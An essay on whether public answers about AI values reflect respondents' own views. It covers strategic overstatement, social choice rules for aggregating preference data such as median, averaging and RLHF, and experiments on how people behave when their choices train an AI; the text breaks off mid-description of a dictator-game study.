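# Whether stated public preferences for AI values reflect respondents' own views or their expectations of others

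## What would make a stated preference about AI values a person's own?

Stated preferences about AI values are the answers people give when a researcher or company asks which principles an AI system should follow. Social scientists call these preferences "stated" to distinguish them from the choices people make when those choices have consequences for them. The answers have begun to matter in practice because several AI developers now consult the public on how their models should behave. But a person can have several reasons for naming a principle, some of which have little to do with wanting AI systems to follow it.

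Answers similar to "AI should weigh everyone's interests equally" are popular. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* surveyed 1,000 people about the values that should go into powerful AIs of the near future. Respondents most liked instructions that had the AI consider many possible outcomes and act for the one it believed best for society. They did not want a company to choose the AI's instructions on its own, or policymakers to take advice from AIs that reflected only the policymakers' own values. Public spirit would explain these answers, but so would wariness, since someone who expects whoever controls the AI to bias it in their own favor may ask for impartiality as the safest option on the list.

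### Five readings of one answer

The simplest reading is that the respondent is sincere, and her answer reports what she would want if it alone settled the matter. In this case, she would want an AI that counts a stranger's interests as heavily as her own.

She may instead be exaggerating. Suppose she wants an AI that slightly favours the person using it, but expects most other people to ask for one that serves only its owner. If the developer is going to combine all the answers, she can ask for full equality, hoping the result will be close to the mild favouritism she wants. Her answer is then strategic, meaning that it departs from her sincere answer in order to move the collective result. It is also an overstatement, because it is more extreme than what she wants. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024)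 gives the example of a rater who thinks a chatbot's reply deserves 3 out of 10 but enters 0, to offset the 6s she expects from everyone else. Whether this works depends on how the developer combines the scores. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same problem and sets out a formal condition under which no rater gains by misreporting, whatever the others report.

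A respondent may also hold a conditional preference, which is sincere but depends on what other people do. She might accept an impartial AI if everyone else must accept one too. For example, a tenant negotiating with a landlord through AI assistants may want hers to represent only her interests if the landlord's assistant represents only the landlord's, but be content with fairness if both assistants must be fair. Her survey answer is honest but incomplete, because the form had no room for the condition.

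A respondent may also be passing on what she takes to be the general view. When asked what AI "should" do, some people hear a question about what society thinks it should do, and a respondent who has never considered the matter can draw on familiar phrases about fairness. Finally, she may be influenced by social desirability, the pull towards answers that make her look good to an interviewer, to the other members of a discussion group, or to herself.

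Most of these readings involve beliefs about others, meaning what a respondent thinks other people want, will answer or will do, but those beliefs play different roles. The overstater has a belief about how others will answer, the person with the conditional preference cares how others will act, and the person repeating the common view has a belief about what others think. Other kinds of belief can change even a sincere answer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which researchers primed people to think differently about an AI agent's abilities, and the preferences those people stated about its behaviour changed.

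On the survey form all five respondents tick the same box. They come apart only when something about the situation changes.

| Why she says "equal weight" | If her answer alone decided the matter | If her answer counted for nothing | If she learned that others are less selfish than she had supposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere wish | Asks for equal weight | Gives the same answer, perhaps with less thought | Does not change her answer |
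| Overstatement | Asks for the milder thing she wants | Has no reason to exaggerate, so gives the milder answer | Exaggerates less, because there is less to offset |
| Conditional preference | Asks for equal weight if the rule binds everyone, but not if it binds only her own AI | Gives the same answer, with the condition still attached | Accepts equal weight more readily, even where nothing compels the others |
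| Report of society's view | Has to consult her own view, which may differ | Repeats the supposed common view | Leans further towards equal weight, since her picture of society has changed |
| Socially desirable reply | Follows her own view, at least if nobody is watching | Asks for equal weight, which costs nothing and looks good | Changes little, or becomes firmer if generosity now looks normal |

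The cleanest of these tests would give one person the whole decision, which no survey can do. Researchers can only vary pivotality, the degree to which one person's answer changes the outcome, or make people believe that it varies. In an ordinary opinion poll, answers have almost no effect on the outcome, which removes the motive to exaggerate. But a respondent who wants to look good, or who is repeating what she takes to be the common view, still ticks "equal weight", and researchers cannot distinguish her from someone who means it.

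Telling people that others are less selfish than they thought is easier to arrange. It is also useful because the overstater moves away from equal weight, while the person reporting society's view moves towards it. These shifts could cancel out in a sample containing both, leaving the average unchanged even though half the people had changed their answers, so an experimenter would have to track individuals. Real respondents will also mix motives, and someone who partly wants impartiality and partly wants to be seen wanting it belongs in two rows.

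### How answers reach a model

Public answers get into AI systems by four main routes, some much more direct than others.

Opinion surveys have the loosest link to what a company does, since it may or may not act on the results. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked users of the company's Claude models in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Because the respondents all used Claude, they were not a random sample of humanity.

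Principles drafted from public votes are more directly connected to how a model is trained. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and have a model judge candidate replies against it. Those judgements become training data. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let 1,002 American adults propose and vote on the principles, after telling them that the result would become rules for training a chatbot. The researchers kept the statements with the broadest agreement and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

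In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's replies. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the first to produce replies that the second scores highly. OpenAI has also used people's rankings to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people from around the world ranked four possible replies to each of a set of prompts. The company compared these rankings with the Model Spec and adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested.

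In citizen forums, a sample of the public learns about an issue and discusses it before answering. In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which also involved several other firms, 503 people from the United States and India discussed how much freedom AI agents should have. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the discussions, presents the forum as a way for companies to draw on considered public views when they develop products, though nothing obliges companies to do so.

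None of this means the public writes the rules. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for Claude in January 2026 after consulting more than a dozen outside reviewers, including the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) quotes Zittrain as saying Anthropic has been open that the document is not a constitution in the legal sense, one that flows from the governed.

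### What goes wrong when the answer is misread

When public answers shape a model, people's reasons for their answers determine whether the model follows their own views or their expectations of others. In the Huang study, the researchers estimated the probability that a member of each of two opinion groups would agree with a statement, multiplied the two probabilities, and kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. A principle that 90% of both groups endorse scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. It would get the same score if hardly anyone would have chosen it alone and the 90% agreed because they thought everybody else did. The rule selects for agreement, which people also produce by giving the answer they expect from others. The developer would then train a model on a principle that few people hold, and could cite a near-consensus to justify it.

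Errors of this sort would cancel out if respondents' beliefs about other people were scattered evenly around the truth, because some respondents would overstate in one direction and some in the other. If most respondents think other people are more selfish than they really are, most of the overstatement goes in the same direction, and a bigger sample does not correct it.

Conditional answers raise a different problem, because the usual formats have nowhere to put the condition. OpenAI notes that its exercise was designed to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts, without necessarily taking in broader social factors such as political persuasion at scale. A person who ranks replies one prompt at a time is judging what she would like this AI to say here. She has no way to add that she would want something else if a million other people's assistants were doing the opposite. (Whether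 a developer should discount an answer that leans on expectations about others is a moral question, and a separate one.)

### Preferences that the question creates

Respondents may often have no view until somebody asks, although all five readings assume that they already have one and report, distort or hide it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place answers on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, where people with no opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In the middle are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. At the other end are settled preferences, which stay the same over time and when the question is reworded.

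Their evidence comes from two existing collections of human ratings. In one, some people scored the same reply more than once, and one rater gave an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Among 44 repeat ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Those shares are uncertain because the researchers had to judge whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a view, and because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with. The other collection, in which people rated how harmful various prompts were, provides stronger evidence. The errors again leaned one way, with less consistent raters giving harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than steadier ones. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

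In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice, but on a fifth of the trials the page showed them the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had picked. They failed to object in 91% of the swaps, and some confidently defended the reply they had just rejected. The sample is small, and the stakes were low because few people have deep feelings about two unfamiliar paragraphs of chatbot text. In the earlier experiments on moral attitudes that Wu cites, participants caught between a third and a half of the swaps as they happened. Detection rates for questions about AI values would probably fall between those in the two sets of experiments, because such questions touch moral convictions but apply them to situations most people have never thought about.

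In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John P. Nelson similarly argues that opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn more, while the values beneath them tend to stay the same. If he is right, a survey is better evidence that people think fairness matters than that they think AI should weigh everyone's interests equally, which is one contestable application of fairness. Revel and Pénigaud are more sceptical, at least about groups. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), they argue that some representations of what a public wants are better than others, but that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form preferences partly through using AI systems, so a system may help produce the answers that developers then use to train it.

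This makes it risky to treat the task as uncovering a hidden true answer. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether people's "true" values correspond to anything real, and whether a developer who claimed to correct for bias could use the correction to remove inconvenient feedback. The earlier definition of a sincere answer still applies, because it depends on what a person would want if the decision were hers. She can work that out for the first time while filling in the form, and it can still be her own view.

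A stated preference does have to be stable to count as a person's own. Ghafouri and colleagues list the usual signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time and under different wordings, it predicts what the person actually chooses, and it fits with her related attitudes. Someone whose answer changes with the wording gives a developer little to follow, even if she answered honestly. But stability is not enough, because someone determined to overstate her view will exaggerate in the same direction every time, and a person who always says what she believes society thinks may be the most consistent respondent in the sample.

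## When does it pay to overstate, and can the counting rule prevent it?

A respondent has a reason to exaggerate only if she cares about the result, believes her answer may affect it, and has some idea of what everyone else will say. Economists worked out the first two conditions for surveys about things nobody buys or sells, such as a cleaner river. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2007) call a question consequential if the respondent thinks the answers might influence what an agency does and cares what it does. A rational respondent should then use her answer to influence the agency, which may or may not mean telling the truth.

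If a question fails either test, economic theory makes no prediction about the answer. People without influence won't necessarily be honest, because they gain nothing from either honesty or lying. Habit or the wish to look good can then determine their answers.

If exaggerating has no downside for a respondent, even a very small chance of influencing a developer gives her the same reason to exaggerate as certainty would. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer will use the survey. In the other 99% of cases her answer changes nothing, so she should give the answer she would choose if she were certain the survey would be used. But if she dislikes lying even slightly, she will weigh that dislike against the expected gain from exaggerating, which shrinks as the chance of influence falls.

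What she should do with her beliefs about other people depends on how the developer combines the answers.

### Exaggeration under averaging

Suppose a developer asks n people how impartial an AI should be, on a scale from 0 (it serves only its owner) to 10 (it weighs everyone's interests equally), and builds the AI to match the average answer. One respondent wants x and expects the other n − 1 people to average m. If she answers r, she expects the overall average to be

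(r + (n − 1)m) / n.

She wants this to equal x. Solving for r gives her best answer:

r = nx − (n − 1)m.

The formula is equivalent to r = x + (n − 1)(x − m). She starts from what she wants, x, and adds the gap between herself and the others, x − m, once for each of the n − 1 others. If the result falls outside the scale, she picks the nearest end.

Suppose five people all want an average of 6, and each expects the other four to average 5. To get that result, each answers 5 × 6 − 4 × 5 = 10. The average is then 10, when honest answers would have produced the 6 they all wanted.

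The table shows what happens to the same five people under different beliefs.

| What each expects the others to average | What each answers | Average of the five answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging makes the exaggeration possible, but mistaken beliefs about the others' answers cause the overshoot. If all five expect the others to answer 6, they answer 6 themselves. If they all expect a different number, the average misses 6 by four times the gap between that number and 6, in the opposite direction, because each person is trying to offset four others. Equal and opposite errors would cancel out. If one person expected 5, another expected 7 and the rest expected 6, their answers would be 10, 2, 6, 6 and 6, and the average would still be 6.

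However, accurate beliefs do not stop people from exaggerating when they want different things. Suppose answers on a scale from 0 to 10 are averaged, and three people want the result to be 3, 4 and 9. If each can see how the others are answering and adjust, they end up answering 0, 2 and 10, for an average of 4. The person who wants 3 finds this too high but cannot go below 0, the person who wants 9 finds it too low but cannot go above 10, and the person who wants 4 is satisfied. The raw answers suggest a public split between extremes, although two of the three people want nearly the same thing. The average itself is still reasonable. Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation* finds that averaging invites strategic answers but leads to a unique equilibrium, a set of answers in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The equilibrium is also efficient, because no other result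 would suit someone better without suiting someone else worse.

As the number of respondents grows, the best answer becomes more exaggerated but has less effect on the average. In a survey of 1,000 people, a respondent who wants an average of 6 and expects the others to average 5.99 would have to answer 15.99 to get it, so her best available answer is 10, the top of the scale. Almost anyone who expects to differ from the others at all should choose one end of the scale. But answering 10 instead of 6 raises the average by only 0.004, compared with 0.8 in the group of five, so a mild preference for honesty would be enough to outweigh the gain.

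Respondents can behave this way without knowing the formula. Someone who thinks that other people will ask for selfish AIs only has to feel that she should exaggerate in the other direction. But she does need some idea of how the developer will count the answers, and public consultations rarely explain this in much detail.

### Why the median resists exaggeration

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. If the five people who want 6 answer honestly, both the median and the average are 6. But with the median, unlike with the average, none of them can do better by giving a different answer, whatever she believes the other four will say.

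Suppose a respondent wants 6 and the median, including her honest answer, is 5. Changing her answer to 10 would leave the median at 5, because her 6 is already above it. She could move the median only by answering below 5, which would push it down, away from what she wants. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the median is above her ideal. The rater who enters 0 instead of 3 to offset two 6s lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6.

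*The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2026) traces this result to the economist Hervé Moulin, who in 1980 described the rules that are strategyproof on a single scale. His proof requires "single-peaked" preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes results less the further they lie from it in either direction. Many views about AI fit this description, but some do not. A person might want an AI to be wholly impartial (10) or, failing that, wholly loyal to its owner (0), because people can plan around either, and dislike every mixture. If the other four answers are 0, 0, 5 and 10, her honest 10 makes the median 5, the result she likes least, while a false 0 makes it 0, which she prefers.

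Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the median's protection extends to any fixed position in the ordered list of answers, such as the point a quarter of the way up. This gives a developer some freedom to be cautious. When asking how strict an AI should be about dangerous requests, the developer could adopt the level that only a quarter of respondents consider too lax, and nobody would gain by misstating their answer.

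Miller shows that a similar rule works when people report a range of acceptable behaviour instead of a single point. In one of his examples, a developer wants to know whether a language model's answers lean too far to the political left or right. Suppose three evaluators accept the ranges 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 on a left–right scale. The median of the lower ends is 2 and the median of the upper ends is 5, so the acceptable range is 2 to 5. Miller proves that a strategyproof rule has to treat the two ends separately in this way, and that averaging them is not strategyproof.

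Even on a single scale, the median has two drawbacks. It ignores how strongly people feel and how far they are from the middle, so a minority could move from mild to desperate opposition without changing the result. (Quadratic voting, which charges people a rising price for extra votes, tries to record strength of feeling without letting people exaggerate for free.) Rollmann also notes that honesty is only a "weakly" dominant strategy under the median, meaning that it never does worse than another answer but may do no better. If all five people who want 6 answer 10, the median is 10, and no one of them can change that by switching to 6. The group gets the same bad outcome as in the averaging example, although none of its members ever had a reason to exaggerate. A developer who uses a median would have to tell respondents about it and persuade them that it makes honesty safe.

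### Where the protection runs out

Many questions about AI behaviour do not fit on a single scale. For example, people ranking a blunt reply, a warm one, a cautious one and a funny one could put them in any order. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, in cases like this, voting rules let somebody gain by misreporting their preferences in at least some situations. This holds for any rule that selects one winner from three or more options, could select any of them, and lets people rank them however they like. The only exception is a rule that always selects one particular person's favourite.

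The theorem does not apply when people's options or preferences are restricted enough. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof because there is nothing to exaggerate. Survey economists often recommend a single yes-or-no question for this reason, although it reveals very little about each respondent. People's preferences may also line up along one dimension, and there is some evidence that group discussion makes this more likely, but a developer cannot count on it.

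Another problem arises when a survey asks several questions whose answers constrain each other. Suppose three people each divide 100 points of an AI's concern among its user, other people directly affected, and society at large.

| | User | Others affected | Society | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Ben | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Chloe | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

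Each person's answers add up to 100, but the medians add up to 80. The developer could scale the medians up to 37.5, 37.5 and 25 so that they total 100, but this brings back the incentive to misreport. If Ana answers 80, 20 and 0 instead of her real view of 60, 30 and 10, the medians become 30, 20 and 20, which scale up to about 43, 29 and 29. Her misreport reduces the total gap between the result and her real view from 45 points to about 37.

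A more sophisticated rule would not solve this problem, which Dietrich and List prove arises whenever three or more issues are connected. Issues are connected if some set of answers to them is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent if any one answer is removed. For such issues, no rule can prevent manipulation while also accepting every consistent set of answers, always giving a consistent result, counting everyone equally and treating rival positions even-handedly. Each of those requirements is hard to give up in a public consultation. The theorem builds on the fact that a manipulation-proof rule has to settle each issue using only the answers about that issue. Otherwise a respondent could change the result on one question by misreporting their view on another, as Ana does.

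The values in a constitution for an AI system are often connected like this. The public could consistently want more privacy, more help for the police and fewer false accusations only until one of them limits the others.

### Averaged morals and majority power

Moral Machine was a website that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A later proposal used their choices to estimate how much weight each person gives to features such as age or the number of people at risk, then averaged those weights and let the car follow the average. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examined this proposal with a simple model in which everyone in the majority shares one set of weights and everyone in the minority shares another.

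Even if everyone is honest, a minority with 30% of the population wins less than 30% of the cases on which the two groups disagree. Under the formula, it wins about 26% if the groups disagree on half of all cases, and about 13% if they disagree on five cases in six. The car uses the average set of weights to rank outcomes, so only the direction of that average matters. The more opposed the groups are, the more closely that direction follows the majority's.

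Strategic answers make matters worse for the minority. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that cancel their effect and leave the average exactly where the majority wants it. In this model, the majority wins every disputed case whenever there is a stable pair of reports, meaning that neither group could gain by changing its own. No stable pair exists when the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that members of a group need not conspire, since each has the same reason to shift her answer.

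In the five-person example, people exaggerate because they are wrong about each other, and everyone loses. Here they know exactly what the others want and how many there are, and the larger group uses that knowledge to get its way entirely. So correcting people's beliefs about each other would not always make an average safer to use.

If a developer takes the median of each weight separately, nobody in this model gains by lying, but the majority wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest, because the median respondent always belongs to the majority. Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which picks one respondent at random and follows her views. People then do best by answering honestly, since theirs might be the only answer that counts, and the minority gets its way 30% of the time on average. The usual objection is that this rule leaves too much to chance and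 ignores everyone who is not picked.

The model is deliberately simple. Real groups are not unanimous, and people who answer questions about car crashes do not know where the average lies or how large each camp is. The model shows what people can do under averaging when they have that information.

### Misreporting in preference learning

In RLHF, combining people's choices between replies is also a way of counting votes. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review work showing that when raters differ, the standard method ranks replies the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average position in people's rankings. A well-known weakness of Borda is that a voter who wants reply A to win and fears reply B can lower B's average by ranking it last, beneath replies she thinks are worse. An and Du note that contributors who understand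 the rule could influence a model in this way, both when they label replies and when they choose which comparisons to provide.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a simple example of how overstating might help a rater when a developer estimates what each rater cares about and adds the results together. In everyday terms, suppose one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both. Reply B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their views on warmth cancel out and only accuracy counts. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5, so their combined benefit falls.

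A single dishonest rater can do far more damage than this. For one recent method, the paper proves that she can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming a strong preference about a feature that no rater, including herself, cares about.

Forbidding such tricks entirely can also leave raters much worse off. The paper uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k raters gives them no more than 1/k of the benefit they would get from the best possible model. This is because such a method has to follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, and either can go badly for nearly everyone.

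The paper's own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. The developer first uses each rater's choices to estimate how much weight that rater gives to each feature of a reply, with a margin of error. The developer then takes the median weight for each feature across the raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, the medians could take a range of values, so the developer chooses the model that does best under the least favourable of them.

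Two guarantees follow, up to constants and slowly growing factors. If k raters each judge n pairs of replies, and replies have d relevant features, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n). Halving this limit takes four times as many judgements from each rater. The limit also depends on how widely the rater's comparisons cover the ways the model might behave. The model's shortfall from the best possible one has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). The first part comes from using a median instead of an average, and it falls as the number of raters grows. The second comes from errors in estimating raters' weights, and it grows with the number of raters unless each makes more judgements. Doubling the panel without increasing this second part takes four times as many judgements per person. The method therefore suits a small panel whose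 members each answer many questions, whereas public consultations tend to recruit many people and ask each of them only a few.

The guarantees also require that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. This assumption rules out the connections between issues that create the problem in Dietrich and List's theorem. For example, the proof would no longer apply if making a model warmer always made it somewhat less accurate.

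A different approach is to stop people from reporting how strong their preferences are. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer can make honest answers each person's best strategy by treating each decision the AI will face as a separate vote between two options and counting only which side each person takes. Random dictatorship also belongs to this family of rules. The developer does not need to hold a lottery, because a single model that varies its answers can reproduce the lottery's average effect on everyone.

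Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if raters never waver between two replies and the training questions match those the model will face in use. Under these conditions each comparison counts as one vote, so raters cannot exaggerate how strongly they feel. In the example of the two raters they can, because the developer adds up estimated strengths of preference. Real raters do waver, which leaves them a little room to exaggerate. Someone who would honestly choose reply A seven times out of ten can choose it every time and so appear to feel more strongly than she does. The result also assumes that the model mixes its answers in proportion to the votes, so it does not cover a model trained to give only the top-scoring reply.

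Ignoring how strongly people feel can also do harm. If a few people care enormously about something and most lean slightly the other way, following a randomly chosen person (random dictatorship) will usually override those who care most. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how bad this can be. They then tested random dictatorship on real choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, responding to trolley problems and rating chatbot replies, the last from 2,387 people. It lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit, because the four datasets did not contain such lopsided conflicts. However, this result depends on estimates of how strongly people feel, which the researchers derived from the same choices, assuming those choices were sincere.

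### Do people take advantage?

All of this work on AI training consists of proofs and calculations about what raters could gain by lying, with no observed cases of raters doing so. Dietrich and List distinguish between having an opportunity to manipulate a result and using it. Whether people use it depends on how much they know about others' answers and whether they care about being truthful.

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which participants voted on how to divide a fixed budget among public projects, the same kind of task as dividing 100 points of an AI's concern. When the votes were averaged and the best strategy was easy to see, participants gave the extreme answers that theory predicts. Under a median adjusted to fit the budget, theory predicts frequent honesty, but the results were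 mixed.

*(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2008), an earlier experiment with the Borda count, found surprisingly little manipulation, even among participants who knew that they had better information than others about what everybody wanted. Manipulation became much more common when participants could also see how the others had voted. This bears on AI training because RLHF resembles the Borda count. People who rate chatbot replies do not normally see one another's answers, and few of them could say how a developer turns those answers into a model, so they are closer to the participants who rarely manipulated.

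Many raters also fail an earlier condition for answering strategically. Someone paid to compare thousands of replies may not care how the model turns out. Participants in a public exercise on AI values are more likely to care, and the organisers often tell them their answers will matter, but participants still have to guess what other people will say. The most likely strategic respondents are therefore members of organised campaigns, who have a stake in the result, can share information and may take the trouble to learn the counting rule. Experiments on people who know they are training an AI give more direct evidence of strategic answering than laboratory elections do.

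Uncalculated exaggeration is harder to rule out. A person may answer 10 because she is used to asking for more than she wants, as in haggling. Using the median limits the effect. If five people all want a 6 and two of them answer 10, the median stays at 6 while the average rises to 7.6. But the median would not make those two answer more honestly, because they never worked out whether exaggerating would help them.

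### Answers that no counting rule can correct

Every theorem about strategyproof rules assumes that each person has a preference and decides whether to report it. Such a rule removes the gain from reporting a different preference, so it has no effect on people who are not trying to gain anything.

Conditional preferences are one such case. The tenant negotiating with her landlord might want 9 on the impartiality scale if his assistant must follow the same rule, and 2 if not, so she lacks the single ideal point that Moulin's proof requires. If the question does not mention the landlord, she picks a number based on her guess about whether other people's assistants will follow the rule, and that guess is counted as a preference. If most respondents guess pessimistically, the median will be low even if all of them would accept 9 under a rule that bound everyone. The developer could avoid this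 by saying in the question who the rule will bind, but that changes the survey, not the counting rule.

The counting rule doesn't filter out borrowed opinions either. Suppose three of five respondents would each choose 5 if the decision were theirs, but answer 8 because they think 8 is the accepted view. The other two answer 5 and 6. The median is 8, and following one respondent at random would also give 8 three times out of five.

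## Do people answer differently when they know the answer will shape an AI?

People sometimes choose differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices. Most of the evidence comes from games played for small sums of money, in which researchers can compare choices that affect only the player and a partner with choices that also train an AI.

In one such game, the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but many people refuse low ones.

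In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people play 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed those of $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 randomly chosen participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. A webcam icon reminded this group of the training on every round. The other 103 participants heard nothing about training.

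The trainers refused unfair offers more often. The paper shows refusal rates only in charts, but its test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread among participants). Psychologists would usually call that a small to medium effect.

Refusing unfair offers cost participants little. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 in that round cost them 15 cents. If each amount came up equally often, someone who refused every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. The bonus rate was due to rise to 15% in the follow-up session, where an AI that offered $5 instead of $2 would earn them another 45 cents in a round that counted toward the bonus. The trainers could therefore have refused unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later.

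A second experiment, with 339 recruits, tested this explanation by adding a group who were told that only other participants would face the AI they trained. This group refused more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for people training an AI they would face themselves. The difference between the two training groups was well within chance. Both also refused more $4 offers than the control group, which had not happened in the first experiment.

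Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same general result in five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants came back for a second session after the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained an AI in the first session kept refusing unfair offers at the higher rate.

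### Teaching, a sincere wish, or habit

The "for others" group makes it hard to explain the refusals as an investment in one's own future winnings. But people can also teach strategically on behalf of someone else. A player who thinks $4 is acceptable might refuse it because she expects other trainers to be too lenient and wants to pull the AI back towards an even split. The extra refusals of $4 offers are consistent with this kind of overstatement, which averaging rewards, but also with a sincere belief that an AI should meet a higher standard than a stranger on the internet.

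A player who refuses $3 while training an AI may be sincere, which is easy to miss because the training changes what a refusal means. Without the training, she is deciding only whether she wants the $3. With it, she is also deciding whether an AI should make offers like this one, and she can honestly want the money and still think it shouldn't. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* gives Treiman's example of people who drive extra carefully because they are training a self-driving car. She worries that such a car would be dangerous in a city where drivers routinely run yellow lights. Her concern is a good reason not to use the data to predict how people drive, but it isn't a reason to think the drivers are misreporting how they want the car to drive.

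The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool has suggested that participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking much about the future. The team's next study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), partly supports this explanation. In this study, the AI would learn the responder's role and later respond to proposals from either the participants themselves or other people. A participant training an AI to respond to her own proposals had a selfish reason to accept low offers, since she would earn money now and teach the AI to accept her own low offers later. Across three experiments, participants refused unfair offers anyway.

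This is strong evidence against calculated self-interest. The researchers conclude that people were relying on intuition, which is plausible, but someone who had thought carefully and wanted AIs to stand up to unfair treatment would also refuse. The experiments distinguish both groups from people who maximise their winnings, but not from each other.

Treiman and colleagues raise reciprocity as another possibility in their 2023 paper. Participants may have trained a fair AI for others because they assumed others were doing the same for them, which would be a conditional preference in the terms used earlier. The researchers propose testing this by removing the follow-up session, so that participants have no favour to return. They also never told participants how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what refusing an offer would teach it. A refusal teaches fairness to an AI trained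 to get its offers accepted, but it might teach something else to an AI trained to minimise what the responder gets.

Social desirability could also have played a part. A webcam icon on every round might make anyone feel watched, so the team ran a version without it, and the trainers still refused more. Removing the icon doesn't rule out the possibility that the word "training" hinted that the researchers hoped to see fairness.

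Participants returned two or three days later and still behaved as they had in the first session, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as habit. Strategic teaching cannot explain their behaviour in the second session, because there was no longer an AI to teach. But the first session took about five minutes and involved only 24 choices, which is very little practice for forming a habit. Participants may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or the first session may have changed their minds about which offers are acceptable. Raising the stakes in the second session might help distinguish these explanations, because people acting from habit should be slower to notice that refusing an offer now costs them more money.

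The team's most recent study, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), suggests that awareness of training is not enough to change behaviour. Some participants could choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read about how it would affect future participants. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while the readers refused more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a longer explanation worked no better than a short one. Because participants chose whether to read, the readers may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, a public consultation that explains its purpose on an introductory page will probably mix answers from people who took in the explanation with answers from people who clicked past it.

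### Training an AI that will affect other people

Refusing an unfair offer punishes someone else's greed. Two experiments by a team of economists in Frankfurt and Lyon looked instead at whether people restrain their own. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used the same basic procedure as their second paper. It went as follows:

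1. Students worked through five tedious tasks to earn points worth real money. Everyone did the same work, so nobody in the later stages could claim to deserve more than her partner.
2. The researchers paired the students and randomly made one of each pair the "dictator", who alone decided how to divide the money. She made 30 choices between two divisions. One, the selfish option, always paid her at least as much as the alternative, and often paid her partner less.
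3. A computer picked one of the 30 choices at random and paid both players accordingly.
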